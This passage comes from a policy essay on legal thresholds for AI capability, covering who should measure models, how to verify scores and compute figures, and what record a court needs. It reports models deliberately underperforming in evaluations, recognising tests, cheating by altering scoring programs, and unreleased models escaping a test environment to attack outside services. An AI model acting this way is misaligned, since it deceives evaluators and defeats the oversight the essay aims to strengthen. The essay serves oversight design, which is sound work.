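Developers could reasonably worry that provisional duties would become permanent, because a slow regulator could let the thirty days run out and start again with another "first" reading. The duties should therefore lapse automatically if the regulator misses its deadline, unless the developer caused the delay by withholding access. The regulator should be allowed a single extension, for a stated reason, and should need new evidence to reimpose the duties on the same model. Taking the first reading during the developer's own pre-release testing would remove most of the burden, because the thirty days would then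 overlap with work the developer would be doing anyway.

The law should treat publishing a model's weights more strictly than other kinds of release. A developer that sells access through its own servers can withdraw the model if the second and third readings confirm the breach, but it cannot recall weights it has published. The law should therefore require all three readings before publication for any model whose developer expects it to score near the threshold.

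## Deciding who measures

EU governments measure their own deficits and report them to Eurostat, the EU's statistics office. A country whose deficit exceeds the limit of 3% of GDP may have to cut spending or raise taxes, so its finance ministry has a reason to report a low figure. An AI developer that measures its own model has a similar reason to report a result below the legal threshold.

### Greece's deficit figures

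In March 2004 Greece reported a deficit of 1.7% of GDP for 2003. By September, after a change of government and questions from Eurostat, the figure was 4.6%. Eurostat concluded that the deficit had been above 3% in every year since 1997, although Greece had joined the euro in 2001 based on lower figures.

The European Commission then asked for the power to audit national accounts, but member states gave it much less. Under a 2005 regulation, Eurostat could make special visits to a country's statisticians only after identifying serious problems, and those visits could not go beyond statistical matters.

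In October 2009 a new Greek government raised the reported deficit for 2008 from 5.0% to 7.7% of GDP, and the forecast for 2009 from 3.7% to 12.5%. Eurostat later put the 2009 deficit at 15.4%. A Commission report of January 2010 found deliberate misreporting. Greece's statistical office was part of the finance ministry, which had an obvious interest in the result. Eurostat had published reservations about Greek figures five times since 2004, but it couldn't inspect the government's accounts.

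In 2010 member states gave Eurostat access to the accounts of government bodies at every level. Since 2011 the EU has been able to fine a euro-area country up to 0.2% of GDP for misreporting deliberately or through serious negligence. It fined Spain about 19 million euros in 2015 because the region of Valencia had left health spending out of its accounts.

Greece made its statistical office independent in 2010. Andreas Georgiou, its first head, produced the 15.4% deficit figure. Eurostat accepted it without reservation, but Greek prosecutors charged him with inflating it. In 2017 a court gave him a two-year suspended sentence for sending figures to Eurostat without his board's approval, and in 2023 the European Court of Human Rights found that he had not had a fair trial.

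A false AI test score could go undetected for longer than a false deficit figure. A government has to borrow to cover its deficit, so people eventually discover the debt. If a developer tests a model carelessly and reports a score that is too low, there may be no sign of the error until someone misuses the model.

### When the developer reports

A developer has the best access to its own models, usually knows them best, and can test them as soon as training ends, so most current rules start with the developer's own report. California's SB 53 goes further by letting large developers choose the tests they run. It requires each one to write, publish and comply with its own safety framework, according to a California State Assembly bill analysis.

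In its August risk report, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but called it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from one of the private report's indicators that research was going 1.97 times as fast, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

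Neither phrase is false. But if a legal duty began at a factor of two, the company would have chosen the phrase that kept it exempt, and outsiders would not have seen how close the figure was to that threshold. METR had a similar complaint about an earlier report, from February 2026. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* argues that Anthropic did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low.

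A developer can also change the threshold when a result is inconvenient. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects that if a model crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, the company will change the threshold or find another way to ignore the result. He also expects companies to act if a model is obviously dangerous but technically below the threshold. A law can't rely on the developer's discretion in either case.

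### Outside evaluators working by agreement

A developer can instead invite an outside organisation to test its models. OpenAI has done this since GPT-4, giving evaluators early versions before release. Outside teams tested GPT-5 for long-running autonomy, deception, hacking and help with laboratory work.

These evaluators often have specialist skills that a company lacks and no stake in the result, but they need the company's consent. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes the effects of this. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' unedited reasoning. In return, any of the four could withdraw at any point before approving the use of its non-public information in the report, and METR would not have made the withdrawal public.

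None of the companies could veto the final text, which was an improvement on some earlier agreements. But METR writes that it set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main findings. METR stands by its conclusions, and nothing in the report suggests that they are wrong. Still, a developer can influence an evaluator without paying it, because the developer controls the access that the evaluator needs to do its work.

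A legal trigger would not work if companies could withdraw from testing without disclosing it. A company that expected a high result could withdraw, and a regulator that saw only published results would not know that one was missing.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees and compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive such access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company equipment, workspace and internal tools. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions but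 can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

Some redactions have been broad. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and tell readers when they depended on redacted material. Rivals could well benefit from such evidence, so Anthropic's concern is serious, but it does not justify withholding the evidence from a regulator bound by secrecy.

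OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access" in September. The agreements the company announced on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, are more limited.

| Evaluator and company | Staff and length | Subject | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, continuing | Risks from models and safety practices | Redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Whether models covertly work against their developer | Redactions; restrictions on using what employees say |
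| METR at OpenAI | First of two planned assessments | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One selected run, within agreed access |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Redactions; nothing published about internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Not announced | What happens inside models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

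Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on any request for more access. Transluce takes no payment, will publish which requests OpenAI refused, and can take disputes to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That committee, which will also receive the unredacted report, is independent of OpenAI's management but is not a public authority.

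Apollo Research's team can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or the team establishes it independently. Under terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI may ask the team to redact confidential information, but can't ask for redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) stresses the team's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work.

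Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to OpenAI employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to staff outside the approved list, that no standards yet exist for such work, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators.

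Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. Such a delay is normal for security flaws, because an attacker could use the published details. It makes less sense for a threshold, since a developer can't undo the fact that its model scored 166. A law should require the evaluator to send the reading to the regulator at once and allow a delay only for publication.

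Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison with bank supervision. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff and points out that Anthropic can revoke METR's access at any time.

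The staffing problem is easier to solve than the other two. METR's October assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). If five to ten American firms build the most advanced systems, as Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate, permanent teams of six at each would require 30 to 60 people in total. METR secured about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August, so money should not prevent it from hiring.

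California's AB 1 would address revocable access by having the state assign evaluators, so a developer could not choose a friendlier organisation or end the arrangement after a bad report. Mowshowitz summarises the bill as SB 53 with embedded evaluators and real enforcement. The state's Department of Justice is a co-sponsor, and the bill also provides for a California Frontier AI Preparedness Center.

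Having the state appoint evaluators would not remove their social ties to the companies they evaluate. Bank examiners answer to the government and can still become too friendly with the people they supervise. A review that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York commissioned after the 2008 crisis found that its examiners had been too deferential to banks. Legislators could require evaluators to evaluate a different company every two years and ban them from working for a company for some time after evaluating it. The drawback of rotation is that a new team needs time to learn a company's systems.

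### Government institutes

A government institute doesn't depend on a developer's goodwill for its income, but it may still have reasons to prefer a low reading, for instance if ministers want to help a national company. Its access to the developer's models depends on its legal powers.

The UK's AI Security Institute is part of a government department and tests models by agreement with developers. This access can be useful. For example, the institute has reported an incident in which a model attacked outside systems while being tested. But the institute has no statutory right to test a model if the developer declines to share it.

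The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, also relies on agreements. It began as the AI Safety Institute in 2023. In 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it and rewrote its mission, which no Act of Congress protected. The think tank IFP wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year and authority to advise senior officials and AI companies directly, but CAISI would still need permission to inspect a model.

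The EU AI Office has much stronger powers. Article 92 of the AI Act lets the Commission evaluate a model if the provider's documents are insufficient or if there is a systemic risk to investigate. The Commission can demand access through an interface or other technical means, including the source code, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. A provider that refuses access risks a fine.

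Those experts may come from the scientific panel, which has up to 60 members serving renewable two-year terms. The panel can alert the Commission to a risk but can't issue orders. The Commission chooses the members and decides whether to renew their terms, so their tenure is less secure than a central banker's. The AI Office is part of the Commission and has no independent board.

### Combining several readings

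A panel could combine readings from several organisations to reduce the effect of one bad reading. The result would depend on the rule for combining them. Suppose a developer scores its model at 160, an evaluator it hired scores it at 164, and a government institute scores it at 167. With a threshold of 165, neither the average (163.7) nor the median (164) would trigger the law, but the highest reading would. The median resists one biased reading out of three, but it doesn't help if the developer also chose the evaluator, because two readings may then be biased in the same direction.

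LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate for loans worth trillions of dollars, was calculated from a panel of banks' daily estimates of their own borrowing costs. The administrator discarded the highest and lowest quarter of the estimates and averaged the rest, but traders at several banks still manipulated the rate, sometimes by coordinating their estimates. Discarding extremes guards against an isolated outlier but not against estimators who share an interest in the result. AI developers covered by a burdensome trigger would share such an interest, because they would all prefer low readings.

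Panels can also be slow. The committee of economists that dates US recessions announced in December 2008 that one had begun in December 2007. If AI capabilities rise 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), an AI panel with the same delay would be 14 points behind.

| Who measures | Incentive | Access | Competence | Speed | Who can overrule the reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | To report a low figure | Complete | High | Days | Its own managers, before anyone else sees it |
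| Outside evaluator by agreement | To be invited back | What the developer grants | High in its specialism | Weeks | The developer, by withdrawing |
| Embedded evaluator | To keep access, unless the state guarantees it | Broad, with exceptions | High, and grows with time inside | Days to weeks | The developer now; a regulator or court under a law |
| Government institute | Public safety, but also national policy | By agreement or by legal right | Depends on pay and computing budget | Weeks to months | Ministers or a court |
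| Panel | Mixed, depending on its members | Whatever its members have | Potentially the broadest | Slowest | Whoever appoints it or sets the combining rule |

The best of these options for a legal trigger is an embedded evaluator appointed by the state, with a government institute as the second measurer. The developer should still supply the first reading because it can do it fastest.

### Models that never leave the company

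Developers use new models internally before releasing them, often to write code and run experiments. If a company uses a model for six months before release, and the leading ECI score rises by 14 points a year, a trigger based only on released models will lag by about seven points. A company could also use a model to build its successor and release neither, and then the trigger would never fire.

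According to IFP, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of their test environment in July 2026, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including the AI company Hugging Face. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version before release could not have caught this, because the incident happened much earlier in development. Much of the risk also depends on how a company monitors its models, which a test of the model alone can't reveal.

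If AI speeds up AI research, the gap between internal and public models may grow. IFP thinks this could concentrate economic power in the company that has the better model, or give it a large advantage in fields such as cyber operations and persuasion. A public index would not show the growing gap, because it can include only models that its maintainers can test.

A legal definition should cover "any model the developer has trained or uses, whether or not it has released it". Each developer could keep a register of its models above a compute threshold, and the evaluator could test them on fixed dates, regardless of when they are released. METR's work with the four companies is a useful precedent because it assessed each company's most capable internal models during a set month. The results could go to the regulator in confidence, on a timetable like the monthly one in California's SB 27.

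But full confidentiality would go too far. Under Transluce's agreement, the public will learn nothing about the internal-only model Transluce tests. A regulator could announce that an unnamed internal model had crossed the threshold, which would reveal little to competitors and let the public check that the law was working.

### An index kept by a private body

A law that names the ECI gives Epoch AI, a private research group, some control over who has legal duties. Epoch did not ask for this role and improves its method for scientific reasons. The law should specify who can adopt changes to the index. When a US federal agency incorporates a private standard into a regulation, it must specify the edition, and a later edition has no legal force until the agency adopts it. The same rule would suit an AI index. Epoch could propose a new version, but only the regulator could give it legal effect.

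Whether a trigger fires also depends on whose version of the index is used. According to Bot Mutiny, METR estimated in November that scores on Anthropic's in-house version had recently grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. IFP notes that Epoch's own index showed no recent speed-up as of August. A trigger set at 1.5 times the old rate would fire only on the first of these readings.

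The index also needs funding. OpenAI funded the development of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark that Epoch includes in the ECI, and had access to most of its problems. Epoch did not publicly disclose the funding until December 2024, when OpenAI announced a record score, and later admitted that it should have been more open. A developer challenging a legal finding, especially a rival of OpenAI, would raise this arrangement, even though it does not show that any score is wrong.

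A public body should pay for any index a law relies on, and developers should not choose who maintains it. Credit ratings show the risk of letting the parties being rated pay. US regulators wrote private agencies' ratings into rules on what banks and funds could hold, while bond issuers paid for those ratings. Before 2008 the agencies gave top ratings to mortgage securities that then collapsed, and in 2010 Congress ordered regulators to remove the ratings from their rules.

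The law also needs a replacement in case the index disappears. When LIBOR was ending, Congress had to pass a statute in 2022 to supply another rate for contracts that named no workable substitute. A research group can run out of money much faster than banks abandon a benchmark. The regulator should hold a copy of the code, the benchmark questions and the past scores, with a licence to continue the index itself.

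### Protecting the measurer and settling disagreements

Georgiou's prosecution shows that formal independence is not enough. The head of an AI measurement institute also needs a fixed term, protection from arbitrary dismissal, and legal immunity for findings made in good faith. The state could fund the institute by collecting a levy from developers, so that no company pays its own evaluator. Congress chose this kind of funding for the board that inspects US auditors in 2002, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom.

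The institute should publish its method, including the rule for combining results, before it takes any measurements, so that a court or a rival expert can check whether the institute followed it. It should keep the test questions secret so that developers can't train on them.

Eurostat's experience before 2010 is the best argument for rights of entry. The institute needs to be able to test internal models, inspect training records and monitoring logs, read relevant internal messages, and interview employees without a manager's approval. Employees who answer honestly need protection from dismissal. Developers have good reason to worry about leaks, so evaluators should work on the company's premises and use its equipment where possible, and they should face criminal penalties for disclosing secrets.

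A second measurer is useful only if it is independent of the first. METR works with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, partners with the UK institute and gives technical help to the EU AI Office, which suggests that few organisations can do this work. If METR made the first measurement and advised whoever made the second, the results might agree because both contained the same mistake. A law should require the two measurers to have different staff, test questions and funding.

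The law should also specify what happens when two measurers disagree. Averaging their readings would reward a developer for reporting a low score. Suppose each reading has a standard error of one point. Two honest, independent readings of the same model would differ by more than 2.8 points only about 5% of the time, so a smaller gap would attract little suspicion. If the institute finds 166 and the developer reports 163.4, the average is 164.7, just below a threshold of 165.

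The institute's result should be decisive, and the developer's should serve only as a check on it. If the two results differ by more than chance would normally explain, a third measurer, chosen at random from the regulator's list, should repeat the test within thirty days. In the meantime, the institute's result would apply but trigger only provisional duties. The median of the three results would then be final unless a court found that someone had not followed the published method.

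## Verifying the reading

An honest evaluator with full access can still report the wrong score. The score will be too high if the model saw the answers in training or cheated, or if the graders were lenient. It will be too low if the testers used poor tools or stopped too early, or if the model refused to answer or held back. A developer facing new duties will look hard for errors that raised the score but has no reason to look for errors that lowered it, so the law has to require someone else to look for those.

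### How much depends on the testers' effort

A language model on its own only produces text. To test it as an agent, evaluators connect it to software, called scaffolding, that carries out its commands and returns the results. In 2024 Yang and colleagues at Princeton asked GPT-4 Turbo to repair 300 faults in real programs. It repaired 2.7% when it received some relevant files and had to answer at once, 11% when it could use an ordinary command line, and 18% when it could use commands designed for language models.

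Extra computation at inference can matter as much. Brown and colleagues (2024) found that an open DeepSeek model repaired 15.9% of the faults on the same benchmark with one attempt at each and 56% with 250 attempts at each, counting a fault as repaired if any attempt worked. That measure is right for an attacker who can see which attempts succeed. In March 2026, researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute published tests of seven models on simulated computer networks, one of which takes 32 steps to attack. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off.

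Even the layout of a prompt can change a score. In an extreme case, the accuracy of Llama 2 13B, a small, early model, varied by up to 76 percentage points when Sclar and colleagues (2023) changed only details such as spacing and punctuation.

Further training can improve a model's performance more than better scaffolding can. METR found in 2024 that OpenAI's later training of GPT-4 had raised its success on a set of agent tasks by 26 percentage points, about as much as the improvement from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4. METR's work on the scaffolding added 8 points, which could have been due to chance.

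A regulator can check for weak elicitation by paying a second team to try to raise the score and by doubling the token budget until the score stops rising. Runs at 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160 million tokens per task use 310 million in total. At an assumed price of $5 per million tokens, that costs $1,550 per task, or $155,000 for 100 tasks.

The score may keep rising indefinitely as testers put in more effort, so the law also needs to limit that effort. The limit should match what the kind of user the law is guarding against could afford. A test for help with petty fraud might allow $100 of computation per attempt, and a test for attacks by a foreign state might allow $1 million.

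If a developer plans to publish a model's weights, the test should include fine-tuning, because anyone will be able to fine-tune them after release. Before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI trained a version of the larger one to be as good as possible at hacking and at biology tasks relevant to weapons. That version still did worse than o3, which OpenAI had already placed below its "High" threshold. This is much better evidence than a test of the ordinary model would have been.

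Safety training also lowers scores, because a model that refuses to discuss viruses gets no marks on a virology test. Evaluators therefore need a version that does not refuse. Only the developer can supply that version, and the developer has to guard it more closely than the public model.

### Seen answers, cheating and changed scoring

If a model's training data included the test questions, its score partly reflects memorization. Researchers at Scale AI measured this effect in 2024 by writing about 1,200 new school arithmetic problems to match a popular public set. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, while the leading models scored about the same on both sets.

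A regulator can make the same comparison, but it needs many questions. Suppose a model scores 80% on the public questions and 72% on new ones of equal difficulty. With 400 questions in each set, the standard error of the difference is 3 points, so an 8-point gap is unlikely to be chance. With 100 in each, the standard error is 6 points and the same gap is inconclusive. Writing the new questions is the main cost, and the regulator has to replace them once they leak.

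Models also cheat, for example by changing the program that scores them. URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026) reports that 16% of successes on hard tasks involved cheating in METR's tests of agents from four AI companies early this year. At that rate, a model that succeeded on 50 of 100 hard tasks would have an honest success rate of 42%. Someone has to read the logs to find such cases. A cheat should count as a failure on the task, but the evaluator should report it, because a model that can break into the scoring program has shown some skill at hacking.

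A changed scoring rule is the easiest error to detect. If the evaluator has kept every answer, it can score the same answers under the old and new rules and see how much of the change in score came from the rule. With automatic scoring, this takes almost no work.

### Too few hard tasks

Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated AI research have reached their ceiling, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary of the company's report.

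A shortage of hard tasks also makes a low result less conclusive. If a model failed all five 16-hour tasks in METR's earlier suite, its true success rate on such tasks could still be as high as 45% at 95% confidence. If it failed 20, the upper limit would be 14%, and it would take 59 straight failures to bring the limit down to 5%.

Hard tasks are expensive to prepare because people have to attempt them first. Four human attempts at each of 59 tasks lasting 16 hours would take almost 3,800 hours of expert time, or about $380,000 at an assumed $100 an hour. That is little compared with the cost of training a leading model, but the work takes months, so the regulator has to order the tasks well before any model is close to the threshold.

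### Models that behave differently when tested

Evaluators have observed models underperforming on purpose. In December 2024 Apollo Research reported that several leading models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did worse on arithmetic after reading that a high score would lead to the removal of that ability.

Models can often recognise a test. Needham and colleagues (2025) showed models records of conversations and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have correctly picked the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. An OpenAI researcher argues in *Personal Statement on AI Risk* that models' growing awareness of their situation is destroying people's ability to evaluate how models act when they believe nobody is watching, and that models will increasingly seem aligned even when they are not. His concern is mainly how models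 would behave. A model can know that it is in a test and still do its best, but to apply a threshold, evaluators have to establish that it did.

To check whether a model is deliberately underperforming, evaluators compare its scores in settings that differ only in how much they resemble a test, see whether it fails easy questions but passes harder ones, and read its written reasoning. With access to the weights, they can also examine its internal activity, or fine-tune it on correct answers and see whether its score jumps.

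The AI Futures Project thinks such fine-tuning would probably expose a model that underperformed on AI research tasks. It would also have automated auditors search the company's research for any attempt to train a model to underperform. Experiments partially support this view. Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) trained models to hide abilities and found that a few good demonstrations were often enough to restore them. In a later exercise by the UK's AI Security Institute and partner organisations, one team trained five models, some of which underperformed in tests, and a second team could not reliably tell which ones. Training on correct answers was the most dependable way to restore the hidden ability.

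Fine-tuning can also teach a model something new, so a jump in its score does not prove that it was holding back. An evaluator can give the same training to a comparable model that nobody suspects of this, and compare the gains. This takes days of computing and staff time, and the developer has to provide access to the weights.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In its August risk report, Anthropic claimed that as of July there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their developer did not intend. METR reviewed that claim in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR's best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because Anthropic's models had limited capabilities and less because of its safeguards and alignment training. METR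 called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, without the access that METR's embedded team later received. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions after hearing the company's comments.

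Doubt about whether a method can detect high-risk models matters more than agreement about the risk. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is high-risk. If a method rates 95% of low-risk models "low" but also 70% of high-risk ones, a "low" rating reduces that chance only to 16%. If it instead rates just 10% of high-risk models "low", the same rating reduces the chance to 3%. An evaluator must test the method on models with known faults to find out which kind it is.

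METR's agreement also depends on the capability readings, which are least reliable if the models are misaligned enough to hide what they can do. Anthropic acknowledges this limitation in its own report, where it says its models might have stronger covert capabilities and more frequent awareness of being tested than it believes.

### What can support a finding of "below the threshold"

One genuine success shows that a model can do something, but a failure shows only that these testers did not get it to succeed with these tools in the time they had. For that reason, a finding of "below the threshold" should need more evidence than a low score. The evaluator should have to show that:

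- it tested a version that does not refuse, with tools and a budget at least as good as the feared user's;
- a second team tried to raise the score and could not raise it above the threshold;
- there were enough hard tasks for the upper limit of the estimate, as well as the score itself, to be below the threshold;
- it looked for deliberate underperformance, including by fine-tuning;
- the same test detects the ability in a model or person known to have it.

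The last condition is easy to forget. If nobody has ever passed a hacking test, a score of zero could come from a broken server as easily as from a weak model. Having a human expert take the test once, to check that it can be passed, costs a few days' pay.

A finding needs an expiry date, because new scaffolding can make an old model more capable. The law should also allow a third result, "not established", so that an evaluator with inconclusive evidence doesn't have to record the model as "below" the threshold.

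### Checking a compute figure

A compute figure is easier to check than a capability score, because computation requires chips and electricity and often leaves invoices. Governments have hardly started checking, however. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) found that the EU, the US and the UK had all relied on figures reported by developers, and that none had an independent technical way to verify them.

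The developer's own records are the most detailed source. They should list the numbers of parameters and tokens, and also the chips used and their running time, so an inspector can calculate the total training compute from each pair and compare the results. An inspector can also rerun a short part of the training from a saved copy to check whether the result matches. Of the eight treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, three include such reruns and seven include on-site inspectors. Reruns can expose a false account of a declared run, but they don't help inspectors find runs that the developer left out.

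Cloud companies already record how many chips each customer uses and for how long, for billing. Suppose a developer declares 9×10^24 FLOP, just below the EU's threshold, and its bills list 9 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips. If each chip averaged 4×10^14 useful operations a second, the true total was 1.3×10^25 and the model is over the threshold. If the chips spent more time waiting for data and averaged 2.8×10^14, the declaration is correct. The bills don't record this speed, but a rerun can measure it directly. Bills from one cloud company also omit any chips that the developer owns or rents elsewhere.

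Software can help find undeclared training by analysing power use, network traffic and chip activity. Ansari cites classifiers that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. But when training is rare, most of the jobs flagged at that accuracy can be something else. Suppose 100 of 10,000 cloud jobs are training runs and the software is right 95% of the time about both kinds of job. It will flag 95 training runs and 495 other jobs, so about five out of six flags will be wrong. Nobody has systematically tested how well such software works when a customer tries to disguise the job.

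Electricity use limits how much computation a site can have done. If an H100 and its share of the building use about 1 kilowatt, a run of 10^25 FLOP at 4×10^14 operations a second per chip takes about 7 million kilowatt-hours. A site with H100s that used only 1 million kilowatt-hours cannot have hosted that run. High consumption is much weaker evidence of AI training, because weather simulations and other heavy computing also use a lot of power. Ansari found no published study of how often people relying on power readings mistake such work for AI training.

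Counting operations on the chip itself would avoid these estimates. The H100 already has counters that do this, but Nvidia designed them for finding faults, and an operator can reach them through the chip's firmware (its built-in control software), so they are useful only if the operator is honest. One proposed design for a secure meter would take up less than 1% of the chip, but no working prototype exists. Ansari cites estimates that development would take between 18 months and four years, and that another four years would pass before enough of the new chips were in use. A programme that started now would therefore be ready between 2032 and 2034.

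Site inspectors can count chips, seal equipment and measure power and network traffic, but they have to know where to go. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that owned them, but had identified the buildings housing only 15%, partly because it looked only for large sites. A site with 5,000 H100s, half the smallest size that satellites can reliably find, could perform 10^25 operations in about two months.

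These methods are good enough today for a domestic law that applies to a few known companies, especially with penalties for false declarations and protection for employees who report them. The AI Futures Project thinks whistleblower interviews might even be enough to verify how a company divides its compute if the penalties were harsh, although it would prefer auditors inside the company. The methods are not good enough for a treaty with a government determined to cheat. For that, Ansari recommends tamper-evident hardware, a standard he compares with the one international nuclear inspectors use.

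### The minimum record

A court may have to judge a reading two years later, when the developer has withdrawn the model and the testers have changed jobs. It will need a record with at least these entries.

| Entry | Minimum content |
|---|---|
| Model version | Name and date; a hash of the weights, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file; standing instructions and safety filters in use |
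| Access level | Whether testers had the written reasoning, a version without refusals and the weights; every request the developer refused |
| Elicitation effort | Prompts, scaffolding, tools, token budget, attempts, fine-tuning and staff hours; whether the score was still rising at the end |
| Task set | Version, scoring rule, number of tasks near the threshold, and results on fresh questions |
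| Uncertainty | The interval and how the evaluator calculated it; every run it excluded, with reasons |
| Dissent | Who disagreed, about what and why, including the developer |
| Sealed copy | Weights, test software, tasks and complete logs, so that someone else can repeat the test |

For a compute reading, the elicitation and task entries would give way to chip-hours, the assumed speed, and a list of the runs included.

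Evaluators already keep parts of such a record. In its review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) separately listed the public and non-public evidence it had used. In its October assessment of research at Anthropic, METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. When METR updated its review of Anthropic's February report, it also published the original, with an appendix on the differences. A law could require all three practices.

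Dissent needs its own entry because experts can interpret the same evidence differently. Brinsa reports that most of the METR staff who worked on the October assessment thought Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. A court applying a twofold threshold would want to know how many disagreed and whether they thought the speedup was larger or smaller.

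Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, partly so that other scientists can judge the evaluators. She writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control, so if evaluators publish only a verdict, the public has to trust an expert's opinion. But publishing everything would reveal test questions and trade secrets. METR, for example, published its methods for investigating an OpenAI security incident, but not its prompts or code. The regulator can publish a shortened record and keep the complete one for a court, a second evaluator and the developer.

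Storing the sealed copy costs little, since a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on an ordinary hard drive. The copy is also a target for theft, so the weights should stay in the developer's most secure storage, while the regulator holds the hash and the test materials. Anyone who repeats the test can then use the hash to confirm that the model is the same one. A repeated score will rarely match the original exactly, so the comparison should allow for the stated uncertainty.

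The developer should keep the copy for as long as anyone can challenge the finding, and for at least several years. Anthropic recently discovered that one of its safety filters had contained a gap for eleven months, and it revised an earlier risk rating as a result.

Some findings should survive gaps in the record. If the elicitation entry is incomplete, a finding of "above the threshold" can still stand, because more elicitation effort would only have raised the score, but a finding of "below the threshold" should lapse until someone repeats the test.

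## Deciding what a breach sets off and how it ends

When a regulator has a well-documented finding that a model is above the threshold, the law can impose a consequence automatically, presume that the model is dangerous unless its developer proves otherwise, or let an official decide whether to act.

### Automatic consequences, presumptions and discretion

American banking law has tried both discretion and automatic rules. In the 1980s, regulators could close an insolvent savings institution but often waited, hoping it would recover. The clean-up cost taxpayers about $124 billion. In 1991 Congress therefore tied the regulators' duties to a bank's capital, which absorbs its losses. A bank whose capital falls below one level must submit a plan to raise more. If its tangible equity drops to 2% of its assets, the regulator must normally take over the bank within 90 days or document why another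 course would be better.

The automatic rule made it harder for regulators to wait, but it relied on banks' reported capital, which often fell only after the banks were already in serious trouble. In 2011 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that the rule had not prevented widespread losses to the deposit insurance fund during the financial crisis. An AI trigger would also be set off late if it relied on tests that a regulator runs only at release.

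A rebuttable presumption, as in the EU's AI Act, gives the developer of a harmless model a way to have its duties lifted. But a developer can submit thousands of pages and then wait, so the law should set a deadline for the regulator to answer and keep the duties in force until it does.

Discretion suits cases that nobody foresaw, such as a model with a mediocre overall score but exceptional hacking ability. But officials with discretion can also be persuaded not to act. The 1991 banking rule suggests a compromise for AI, in which the regulator must act within a fixed time or publish its reasons for not acting, so that voters and courts can examine the decision.

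### How much evidence each consequence needs

The probability of a breach that a regulator needs before acting depends on how much harm a false alarm would do compared with a missed breach. Writing a report takes a developer a few days, while a halt could cost it billions of dollars, so the two need different amounts of evidence.

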